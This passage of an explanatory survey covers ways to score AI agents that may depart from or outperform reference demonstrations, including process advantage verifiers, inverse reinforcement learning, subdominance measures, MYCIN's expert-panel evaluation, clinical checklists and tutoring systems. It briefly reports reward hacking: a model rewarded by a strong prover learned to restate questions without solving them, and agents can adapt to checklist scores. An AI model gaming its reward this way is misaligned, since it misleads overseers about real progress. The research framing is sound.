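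When the graders had to choose the best of eight solutions, however, the one trained on Qwen's completions averaged 65.9% across seven sets of problems, slightly more than the 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. Taking the most common answer did slightly better than either, at 66.2%. Labels based on success seem better suited to predicting success than to finding errors.

Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the solutions for which the completions and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and the resulting grader found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The filter is a sensible way to remove wrong labels, but it also discards a solution when the judge accepts an unusual step that the completer can't continue from, so the grader trains on fewer examples of good departures.

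### A judging policy that is neither too weak nor too strong

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) score a step by how much it raises the chance of success, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to a solution. They measure this rise as the step's advantage under a separate policy, which they call the prover, and train a model called a process advantage verifier to predict it.

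They use the advantage instead of the value because the value also reflects how likely success was before the step. In one of their examples, one step lowers a promising solution's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and another raises a less promising solution's chance by 20 points. A search that keeps only the highest-value solutions would keep the first and discard the second.

The prover must be able to tell the model's good steps from its bad ones. A weak prover fails after almost any step, and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so in both cases the advantages are close to zero. The researchers made provers of different strengths by taking the best of K attempts by the same model. If the model succeeds with probability p, and the software can always pick out a correct attempt, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the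 time after a good step and 5% of the time after a bad one:

| Attempts (K) | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 4 | 59% | 19% | 40 points |
| 32 | 99.9% | 81% | 19 points |
| 128 | about 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

In their experiments with a 2-billion-parameter language model, a prover that took the best of four attempts worked better than one that took the best of two or 32. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover was more useful than the 27-billion-parameter model itself. This does not show that the smaller prover helped because it was weaker, since it also differed from the model it was judging. Better evidence that a weaker prover can help comes from reinforcement learning, where a 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice for training models of both 2 and 9 billion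 parameters. The models being trained soon became better than their provers, but the provers' scores continued to help.

Very strong provers can also do harm. If a model only restates the question, a strong prover can still answer it from there, so the step gets a high value despite making no progress. When Setlur and colleagues used these values as rewards, the model learned to rephrase the question without solving it.

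Process advantage verifiers made searches for solutions more than 8% more accurate than outcome reward models did. In reinforcement learning, they raised accuracy by more than 6% and cut the number of samples needed to about a fifth or a sixth. The trained model also solved some problems that the original model couldn't solve in 256 attempts.

Setlur and colleagues don't train the model on the prover's opinion alone. For each step, they use:

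score = Q(model) + α × A(prover)

Q(model) is the expected result if the model itself continues, A(prover) is the advantage under the prover, and α sets how much the prover counts. In the earlier example, an agent that can follow up its unusual opening expects 10 from it, so the opening scores 10 − 3α. If the usual opening leads to 5 and has an advantage of 0, the unusual one scores higher when α is less than 5/3. An agent that hasn't yet learned the follow-up would expect only 2, and the prover's −3 would discourage the opening further. This risk appears in Setlur and colleagues' theory, where the guaranteed improvement grows as the prover distinguishes more sharply between the model's steps, but shrinks if the prover's advantages conflict with the model's own.

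### Scoring the steps of tool-using agents

Agents' steps are harder to label as correct or incorrect than steps in a proof, since a search or a click is often neither. *AgentPRM* (2025) therefore scores each action by its "promise", the expected chance of success after it, and its "progress", which accounts for how successive steps depend on one another. It is also harder for agents to estimate the chance of success by repeatedly finishing the task from a given step. A model can restart a maths solution from any line, but an agent that has sent an email can't go back to before it sent it, except in a simulator.

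*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) avoids both the repeated attempts and training a separate reward model. It scores each step by comparing two versions of a language model, before and after reinforcement learning. Such training usually rewards the model for good results and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. In theory, if training finds the best policy for that objective, the change in an action's log probability between the two versions is proportional to the action's advantage when that policy continues. The paper proves that its score recovers this advantage even when the environment is partly random, and reports consistent results across several model families and benchmarks.

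If we scored steps against the best policy, the unusual opening in the earlier example would no longer look like a mistake, because the best policy could follow it up well. But the trained model only approximates that policy. If training never led it to the follow-up, training would not have raised the probability it gives the opening, and the score will still penalize an agent that has found both.

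## Inferring the goal behind the demonstrations

The scores in the previous section need a test of the final result, such as the right answer to a maths problem. For many tasks, nobody can write down such a test precisely. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where drivers balance a reasonable speed against a safe distance from other cars, the curb and pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they didn't think they could specify how much weight to give each of these.

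Inverse reinforcement learning infers those weights from an expert's demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which is a numerical statement of the goal, and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse method looks for a reward function that makes the expert's demonstrations a sensible choice. An evaluator can then add up the reward in any trajectory, the agent's or the expert's. An agent that serves the inferred goal better than the expert gets the higher score.

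### Many goals fit the same conduct

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) studied the case where the expert behaves optimally. It described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for inferring a reward function from the expert's behavior.

Some reward functions in that set are unhelpful. Suppose a driver stays in the middle lane at a steady 100 km/h. The goal might be to stay in that lane, to keep that speed, or both. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every policy is then optimal. So does a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the driver did and 0 for anything else. An evaluator who inferred this last reward function would again be using an agreement score, so no agent could outscore the driver.

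Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. Watching an optimal expert in other environments can remove some of the remaining ambiguity. If roadworks close the middle lane and the driver moves over without slowing down, speed probably matters more than the lane.

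Algorithms also need a rule for choosing among the reward functions that remain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, lists maximum-margin methods as one example. These methods favor a reward function under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin.

### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the expert without identifying the right reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars. A policy's value then depends only on its expected total for each feature, with later steps counting for less:

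value = w₁ × (total of feature 1) + w₂ × (total of feature 2) + …

Suppose the expert scores 0.6 for speed and 0.9 for safety. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the expert's value is 0.69, and if they are 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.84. An agent with the same two scores has the same value as the expert in both cases, so matching the expert doesn't require knowing which weights are right.

The algorithm for finding such an agent works as follows:

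1. It starts with a random policy and estimates its feature totals.
2. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is small enough, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and returns to step 2.

The developers can then choose a policy from the collection by hand, or mix the policies by picking one at random at the start of each attempt, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the mixture performs almost exactly as well as the expert on the expert's true reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function.

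Feature matching is more permissive than an agreement score, because the agent can take different actions as long as the feature totals match. But it still treats a better total as a mismatch. If the number of calls is a feature in the seat-change example, the three-call swap doesn't match the reference's four calls. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), point out that the guarantee also limits improvement, so the agent does neither much worse nor much better than the expert.

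Most imitation methods still aim to match the expert. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that such agents are generally not meant to outperform the expert, although the survey covers some exceptions.

### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire showed that an agent can do better than the expert if the developers know whether each feature is good or bad, even if they don't know how much each one matters.

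Their method treats the problem as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the agent look as bad as possible compared with the expert. The weights must add up to 1, and none can be negative because the developers define each feature so that more of it is better. The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the feature where the agent has gained least over the expert. The agent's guaranteed improvement is therefore its smallest gain on any feature.

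For example, suppose the expert's totals are 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for safety. An agent with 0.7 and 0.5 gains 0.1 on both, so it beats the expert by 0.1 whatever the weights are. An agent with 0.9 and 0.35 gains 0.3 on speed but loses 0.05 on safety. It beats the expert under most weights, but its guaranteed margin is −0.05, so the first agent is the better choice in the game.

Syed and Schapire proved that the best policy in this game never does worse than the expert, apart from estimation errors. They tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway with one expert who drove fast and didn't care about collisions and another who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

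| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both experts' collisions. The game method improved on both experts, but it avoided collisions better when it learned from the bad expert. The fast expert drove at top speed, so an agent had to drive just as fast to be no worse on every feature, and the agent that learned from this expert still had a collision every two seconds. Without an expert, the method produced a slower agent that had no collisions. Requiring an agent to be at least as good as the reference on every feature can therefore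 rule out a sensible compromise.

The improvement over the experts came from the developers' knowledge that collisions are bad, not from the demonstrations. If developers don't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. An agent can't raise one without lowering the other, so the guaranteed improvement falls to zero and the agent goes back to mimicking the expert.

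### Extrapolating from ranked attempts

Rankings also provide information about what counts as better. If someone ranks several poor attempts, an algorithm can look for what improves from the worst to the best and continue in that direction. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea in a method called T-REX and tests it on simulated robots and Atari games.

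T-REX trains a neural network to assign a reward to each situation, so that better attempts have higher totals. Given the network's totals for attempts A and B, it calculates the probability that B ranks higher as:

P(B ranks higher) = exp(total of B) / [exp(total of A) + exp(total of B)]

If the totals are 1 for A and 3 for B, the probability that B ranks above A is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the actual ranking as probable as possible. A reward of zero everywhere would give every pair a probability of 50%, so it fits any clear ranking poorly. To get more data from a few attempts, T-REX compares short stretches of them. It then trains an agent to maximise the learned reward.

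For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues took 12 attempts by a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. They gave the reward network the screen but hid the score and the number of lives.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
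| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and scored more than twice as high in four. A method that only imitated the demonstrations did worse than the average demonstration in every game. This is strong evidence that an agent trained with rankings can outperform its reference, although the table uses the best average from three training runs.

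The researchers also checked the learned reward against the true scores of attempts much better than any demonstration. It extrapolated well in five games. In Pong, it was higher for long games without a clear win or loss, possibly because the demonstrator always lost and the better demonstrations lasted longer. In Hero, the agent scored nothing, probably because the reward extrapolated poorly and the game is complex. With the simulated four-legged Ant robot, the learned reward followed the true one less closely, and in one of the two tests the agent did worse than the best demonstration.

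On Q*bert, the learned reward extrapolated poorly, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had found a way to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. We know this worked because the game has a real score. The learned reward alone would have been weak evidence, and an evaluator who needs inverse reinforcement learning usually has no real score to check.

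Rankings don't have to be perfect. On one robot task, T-REX tolerated ranking errors in about 15% of pairs. When online workers ranked the Atari attempts, 63% to 88% of their rankings were correct, depending on the game, and the agent still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When the attempts came from novice human players and were ranked by true score, the agent beat the best attempt in three of five games.

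### Goals and mistakes

All of these methods assume something about how the expert's conduct relates to the expert's goal. In the seat-change example, the reference procedure releases the old seat before it assigns the new one. The airline might want agents to follow this order for a reason that isn't in the script, or the script's writer might not have thought of swapping the seats. The reference calls would be the same in either case. An agent that swaps the seats breaks a rule if the first explanation is right, but improves on the script if the second is.

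Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy. For any policy, several very different combinations fit equally well:

- The person has an ordinary goal and pursues it with ordinary human biases.
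- The person has no goal, and the planner produces this conduct regardless.
- The person's goal is to take exactly these actions, and the planner achieves it perfectly.
- The person has the opposite of the ordinary goal, and the planner gets everything backwards.

More observation can't identify the person's goal, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is strange enough. Whatever policy an agent chose from observation alone, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

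Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Once a computer program describes the policy, it takes only a few more instructions to define the goal as following that policy, or to reverse both the goal and the planner. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to include the details of human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

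The proof that any goal fits any behavior is simple and hard to dispute, but the claim that realistic explanations are more complex than absurd ones is less certain. It depends on how we measure complexity, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think algorithms need some too.

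### Assumptions that can separate them

Methods usually assume that experts are roughly rational, so they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. A common version makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(value), so an action worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely. This rules out an expert who consistently chooses the worst actions for their goal. The assumption works well for occasional errors, but not for errors that people make consistently.

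*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student underestimated the work, as people often do, but an algorithm that assumes the student is rational might infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them.

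They tried to learn the bias from data. In one version, the algorithm learned how the person planned from tasks with known goals, then applied this to tasks where the goal was unknown. In another, it assumed that the person was close to optimal. Both versions assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks. The researchers tested them on simulated people moving around a grid, some of whom were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards.

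Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better still. Learning the bias required a neural network that could imitate planning, and the network's inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning. Those inaccuracies were a limitation of the networks of the time, so newer ones might do better, but the method would still need one of the two assumptions.

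Comparing several experts can also expose mistakes. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) estimate how skilled each person is in each kind of situation. A person with a skill level of 1 follows the best policy, and one with a level of 0 acts at random. A person with a level of 0.6 follows the best policy 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random. If there are four possible actions and the best policy always takes the same one in that situation, this person takes it 70% of the time, because a quarter of the random picks also land on it. The algorithm learns the skill levels and the best policy together, so it can combine one person's strengths with another's and do better than either.

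This method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot control and chess endgames, by an average of 7%. But it treats mistakes as random. If everyone makes the same mistake, the algorithm cannot distinguish it from correct behavior and will treat it as part of the best policy.

Rankings help because people can often recognise a better attempt even if they couldn't have made it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines when people's preferences contain enough information to recover their goal. It calls a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited data from that model would reveal a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Whether the goal can be recovered depends on how people form their preferences, so an evaluator still has to make assumptions about how they do so. For example, if someone prefers the more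 familiar of two attempts, the algorithm will learn to reward familiarity.

The problem is much smaller if the agent can see its own results. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes an agent that compares its performance with the expert's and follows the expert only where this seems useful. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard method that learned without an expert. But the agent receives the true reward during training, so it doesn't have to infer the goal.

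### Being better on every measure

In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) avoid modelling people's biases. Like Syed and Schapire, they assume that developers know which features matter and whether more or less of each is better. They express these features as costs, such as time taken or energy used, so that lower is better. An agent dominates a demonstration if none of the agent's costs is higher than the demonstration's. The agent is then at least as good as the demonstration, however each person weighs the costs.

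Dominating every demonstration is often impossible, so the researchers measure how far an agent is from doing so. They call this subdominance:

subdominance = sum over cost features of max(0, α × (agent's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1)

The +1 requires the agent to beat the demonstration by a margin, which is 1/α in the units of that cost. The training method learns a separate α for each feature. For a demonstration with costs of 10 and 4, and α = 1 for both, some possible agents score as follows:

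| Agent's costs | From the first cost | From the second cost | Subdominance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 6 and 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 and 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 and 4 (exact copy) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 |

The agent with costs of 8 and 3 beats the demonstration by the full margin on both costs, so it gets the best possible score of 0. An exact copy of the demonstration gets 2. The agreement score ranks them in the opposite order, since it gives a copy full marks.

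However, the agent with costs of 6 and 5 also gets 2. If the two costs matter equally, it is just as good as the agent with a perfect score, but it scores no better than a copy. Cutting its first cost from 6 to 1 would not change its score, because improvement beyond the margin earns no extra credit. Ziebart and colleagues also define a version that uses the largest term instead of the sum. There, the copy scores 1 and the agents that accept a higher second cost still score 2, so a good compromise ranks below copying.

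Because the measure doesn't assume any weights, it can show that an agent is better than a demonstration under all possible weights, but a high subdominance doesn't show that the agent is worse.

An advantage of the measure is that poor demonstrations have little influence. Suppose a second person's costs are 20 and 9. The agent, with costs of 8 and 3, already beats both by the full margin, so the second demonstration adds nothing to its score. A method that matched the average of the two demonstrations would aim for 15 and 6.5.

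Ziebart and colleagues tested this on recordings of 20 people moving a computer cursor to a target, with costs based on distance, speed and acceleration. An agent trained to minimise subdominance dominated 78% of the demonstrations in a separate test set. One trained with a standard inverse reinforcement learning method dominated 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed slow demonstrations from its training data. This shows that minimising subdominance can do what it was designed to do on a simple task, but the researchers measured success with the same features they had chosen for training.

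### Dominance compared with the true reward

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test. Its method, MinSubFI, trains an agent to reduce its subdominance without first inferring a reward function. The researchers tried it on five simulated control tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from partly trained programs. They also collected demonstrations from people who landed a simulated spacecraft with a game controller. The simulators have a true reward, which the researchers kept for testing.

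In the table, T-REX uses the same cost features as MinSubFI. GAIL trains an agent to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the demonstrations. The MinSubFI figures come from the basic version, which trains in the simulator.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | MinSubFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 76 | 194 | 199 | 200 | 198 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 112 | 284 | 195 | 256 | 268 |
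| Hopping robot | 939 | 3,441 | 2,657 | 601 | 1,470 |
| Running robot | 680 | 1,483 | 1,535 | 1,595 | 1,591 |
| Walking robot | 968 | 4,293 | 90 | 489 | 1,688 |
| Landing, human demonstrations | 173 | 303 | −310 | −254 | 193 |

MinSubFI was the only one of the three methods to beat the average demonstration every time. It was particularly useful with human demonstrations, where the other methods failed completely. But it beat the best demonstration on only two tasks, and it scored less than half as much as the best demonstration on the hopping and walking robots. Removing the best demonstrations from the training data affected MinSubFI less than it affected T-REX, except on the running robot.

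The researchers also measured how often each agent dominated a demonstration. MinSubFI did so 1.03 to 2.64 times as often as one demonstration dominated another, while T-REX almost never did. For example, T-REX kept the pole upright almost perfectly but moved the cart much more than the demonstrators had.

Dominance can also be a poor guide to the true reward. GAIL had the highest dominance rate on the hopping robot, 6.40 times that of a typical demonstration, and a method that copied the demonstrators' actions had the highest rate on the walking robot, at 8.73. Both earned less than the average demonstration. A version of MinSubFI that learned its own features had the highest rate for landing the spacecraft, at 2.24, but its average reward was −269.

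On three of the five tasks, the agent that dominated demonstrations most often was worse than the average demonstration. One possible reason is that costs add up over the whole attempt, so an agent that falls over or crashes early can score well because it had less time to accumulate them.

### Choosing the costs

The evaluator has to choose the costs before using subdominance, and leaving one out can make a bad agent look good. If the number of calls is the only cost in the seat-change example, the agent that cancels the booking gets a perfect score of 0 because it makes three calls and the reference makes four. Adding the time the passenger spends without a seat as a second cost fixes this. With α = 1 and time measured in minutes, the swap still scores 0 if the reference procedure leaves the passenger without a seat for at least a minute.

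The version of MinSubFI that learns its own features is meant to reduce this dependence. Unlike the basic version, it needs people to judge the demonstrations, but only by sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It then looks for three costs that explain the sorting. It had the best result on the walking robot, at 2,592, but on the landing task it had the worst result of the MinSubFI versions with both kinds of demonstration.

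Adding many costs for safety creates a different problem, because the agent has to do well on all of them. If an agent has an even chance of beating a demonstration on each cost, and the costs are independent, it will dominate the demonstration half the time with one cost but only one time in 64 with six. The problem is less severe when the costs are related. For example, a cursor that moves more slowly also tends to accelerate less. But each new cost gives the agent another way to do slightly worse than the demonstration, and subdominance penalises it for that however much it improves on the others.

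## Expert panels, checklists and tutoring systems

Evaluators can ask experts in the field to grade the work itself, so they don't have to set penalties in advance. Medical researchers have graded both doctors and computer programs this way for decades. One of the most careful early studies evaluated a program called MYCIN.

### MYCIN and the specialists

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists. A team at Stanford built it in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism responsible.

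The team counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if the experts turned out to be wrong. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by members of the project, explains why they didn't judge it by how patients fared or what the laboratory found. A patient may die despite the best available treatment or recover despite a poor one, and the laboratory may find a rare organism that no specialist would have expected.

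In the first study, five Stanford specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with blood infections. The second used ten specialists, half of them from other centres. The approval rate was about 75% both times, which disappointed the team, who wanted at least 90% before doctors used the program. But the team didn't know what rate a human specialist would have achieved. The raters also knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to judge it more strictly than they would a colleague. One commented that the program couldn't have an adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

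Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. They took ten difficult cases of meningitis and gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had received served as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for each case, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one came from a program. Each specialist first wrote their own recommendation, then classed every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

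| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases where most raters approved (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
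| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's marks were no higher when the raters were blinded, but the studies used different cases and are only loosely comparable. Its 65% was well below the 90% target, but every human prescriber scored lower. MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the study is better evidence that the program was about as good as the specialists than that it was better.

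### What the raters' disagreement implies

*The Problem of Evaluation* reports a later analysis of the same data, which found that two raters agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. Raters accepted a little over half of all prescriptions, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight raters gave the same verdict. Differences in strictness explained almost none of the disagreement, and there was only slight evidence of rival schools of thought.

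Some of the disagreement came from inconsistent raters. On 15 occasions, a rater rejected a prescription identical to their own recommendation, possibly because the dose was different. But much of it reflected differences in practice. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the raters had. The other four rejected this choice because they wanted to add a second antibiotic until the laboratory had identified the organism. If the evaluators had used a single specialist as the reference, MYCIN would have passed or failed this case depending on which specialist they picked.

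The raters were specialists qualified to serve as the reference, yet they averaged only about 70% when scored against one another. Four of them did better than MYCIN, but they may have had an advantage, because they could look at the ten prescriptions before settling on their own.

A panel makes the score depend less on one person's habits, and "acceptable alternative" let raters approve a treatment they wouldn't have chosen. But raters had no category for a treatment better than their own, so if MYCIN recommended something better that a rater had missed, the recommendation could be rated no higher than an acceptable alternative.

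The last column of the table is a rough check on the panel's ratings. The lowest-rated faculty member covered every treatable organism, while the two highest-rated ones each missed one. Ten cases are too few to show that the panel ranked them wrongly, and a coverage check doesn't account for unnecessary antibiotics, which raters can consider. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three antibiotics, and in six of those one or none would have been enough.

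### Checklists and experienced doctors

Medical schools often test clinical skills by having trainees examine or interview actors who play patients. An examiner watches and ticks off items on a checklist, such as whether the trainee asked about sleep or family history. The checklist gives a process score based on a reference, since someone has decided in advance what a competent doctor would do.

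Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, tested whether checklist scores rise with experience. They compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family practice residents and 14 practising family doctors, each of whom did two 15-minute interviews about psychiatric problems. Examiners filled in a yes-or-no checklist and gave a global rating of the whole performance. The practising doctors scored higher than the other two groups on the global ratings but lower than both on the checklists.

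The usual explanation is that experts don't need to ask everything. A doctor who recognises a pattern can go straight to the questions that matter, but loses a mark for every checklist item skipped. The seat-swapping agent lost marks in the same way when it finished the job in three calls instead of four.

But Hodges and colleagues also asked participants for a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In this study, then, the two kinds of score ranked the groups differently, but the result of the interview doesn't show which ranking is right. Examiners may have been responding partly to the confident manner that comes with experience.

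*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared three formats for scoring an exam taken by 144 people: a checklist, a nine-item scale of broad competencies and a global rating. The global rating correlated at 0.85 with the competency scale but only 0.19 with the checklist. Scores on a separate knowledge test correlated weakly but significantly with both broader scales, and not significantly with the checklist. The checklist was also the least reliable of the three. The 0.85 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a general impression of the candidate can influence both scales. However, the knowledge test results are independent of that impression and also favour the broader scales.

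Later research has been more favorable to checklists, and several studies have found that checklist scores rise with training. A checklist's design seems to matter a good deal. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians doing heart scans, found that a checklist could distinguish levels of expertise as well as a global rating. Its items had five-point scales, so examiners could record both whether a doctor did something and how well.

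Another remedy is to limit the checklist to items that help a doctor decide between competing diagnoses, as Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) describe in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*. Earlier research on physical examinations had found that scores from these shorter lists generalised better than scores from lists that covered everything. A doctor loses no points on such a list for skipping routine questions, but still loses points for reaching the diagnosis through a telling sign that isn't listed. The list also depends on who writes it. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors often disagree about which items to include and how much weight to give them.

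The choice of score also affects how people work. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* cites a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students did better on whichever measure they expected, a checklist or broader ratings, and worse on the other. People can adapt after a single announcement, and an agent trained on thousands of checklist scores has far more opportunity to do so.

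### Giving credit in proportion to the panel

Script concordance tests make use of disagreement between experts instead of trying to remove it. Each question describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment and adds a new piece of information. The examinee says how the information changes the suggestion's likelihood or value, usually on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The test's developers give the same questions to a panel of experienced doctors and work out the credit for each answer:

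credit = panel members who chose this answer / panel members who chose the most popular answer

Suppose six members of a panel of ten choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. An examinee gets 1 mark for +1, 0.5 for +2 and about 0.17 for 0. Both negative answers get nothing.

This is fairer than a single answer key to examinees who share a respectable minority opinion. But suppose the new information makes the diagnosis less likely, for a reason nobody on the panel knows. An examinee who understands the reason and answers −1 gets the same mark as one who guessed it. The formula only counts the panel's votes, so no argument or evidence can change the mark.

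The rule also lets an examinee outscore the average panel member by guessing the most popular answer to every question. In the example, such an examinee gets full marks, while the panel's own answers score 0.77 on average.

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to Validity in the Use and Interpretation of Script Concordance Test Scores*, raised further objections. If some panel members answer +1 and others −1, the test gives credit for both answers, even though they contradict each other about the same evidence and at least one is presumably wrong. Examinees can also gain marks by avoiding the ends of the scale, which panel members tend to choose less often.

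These objections affect how we should read a recent comparison between language models and doctors. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy et al., 2025) tested ten models on 750 script concordance questions from ten sets. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. The models matched or outscored medical students on several tests, but did worse than senior residents and experienced doctors. They also chose the ends of the scale too often, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

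Overconfidence is a plausible explanation, and newer models may have less of it. But a model that was rightly more certain than the panel would produce the same pattern and lose the same marks. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need cases where later tests established the diagnosis. They could then check whether the model's extreme answers were right more often than the panel's cautious ones.

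### Two ways for a tutoring program to object

Designers of tutoring software face a similar problem whenever a student does something unexpected. They have developed two main approaches, which err in opposite directions.

A model-tracing tutor contains rules that generate the correct steps for a problem, and usually others that generate common mistakes. John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this approach in the 1980s. After each step, the program looks for a rule that would have produced it:

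1. If a correct rule matches, the student continues.
2. If a rule for a known mistake matches, the program explains that mistake.
3. If nothing matches, the program usually treats the step as an error, or at least can't follow the student any further.

Such a tutor can accept many routes, because its rules may combine in ways that nobody listed. But it still treats an unanticipated valid method the same as an unanticipated mistake.

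Constraint-based tutoring, which the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed in the early 1990s, checks a student's work against principles that every correct solution must obey, rather than trying to follow the student's route. Each principle is written as a constraint with two parts: when it applies, and what must then be true. For example, if a student adds two fractions by adding the numerators, the denominators must be the same. A student who adds 1/2 and 1/3 to get 2/5 breaks this constraint. One who converts both fractions to decimals never triggers it, so the tutor doesn't flag an error, even if its designers never considered decimals.

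Two constraints are enough to separate the three agents in the seat-change example, and whoever writes them doesn't need to know that the swapping tool exists. The first is that if the agent gives up or exchanges a seat, the passenger must have a seat at the end. The second is that the agent may cancel a booking only if the passenger asked for that. The agent that swaps the seats satisfies both constraints. The agent that releases the old seat without assigning another breaks the first, and the agent that cancels the booking breaks the second.

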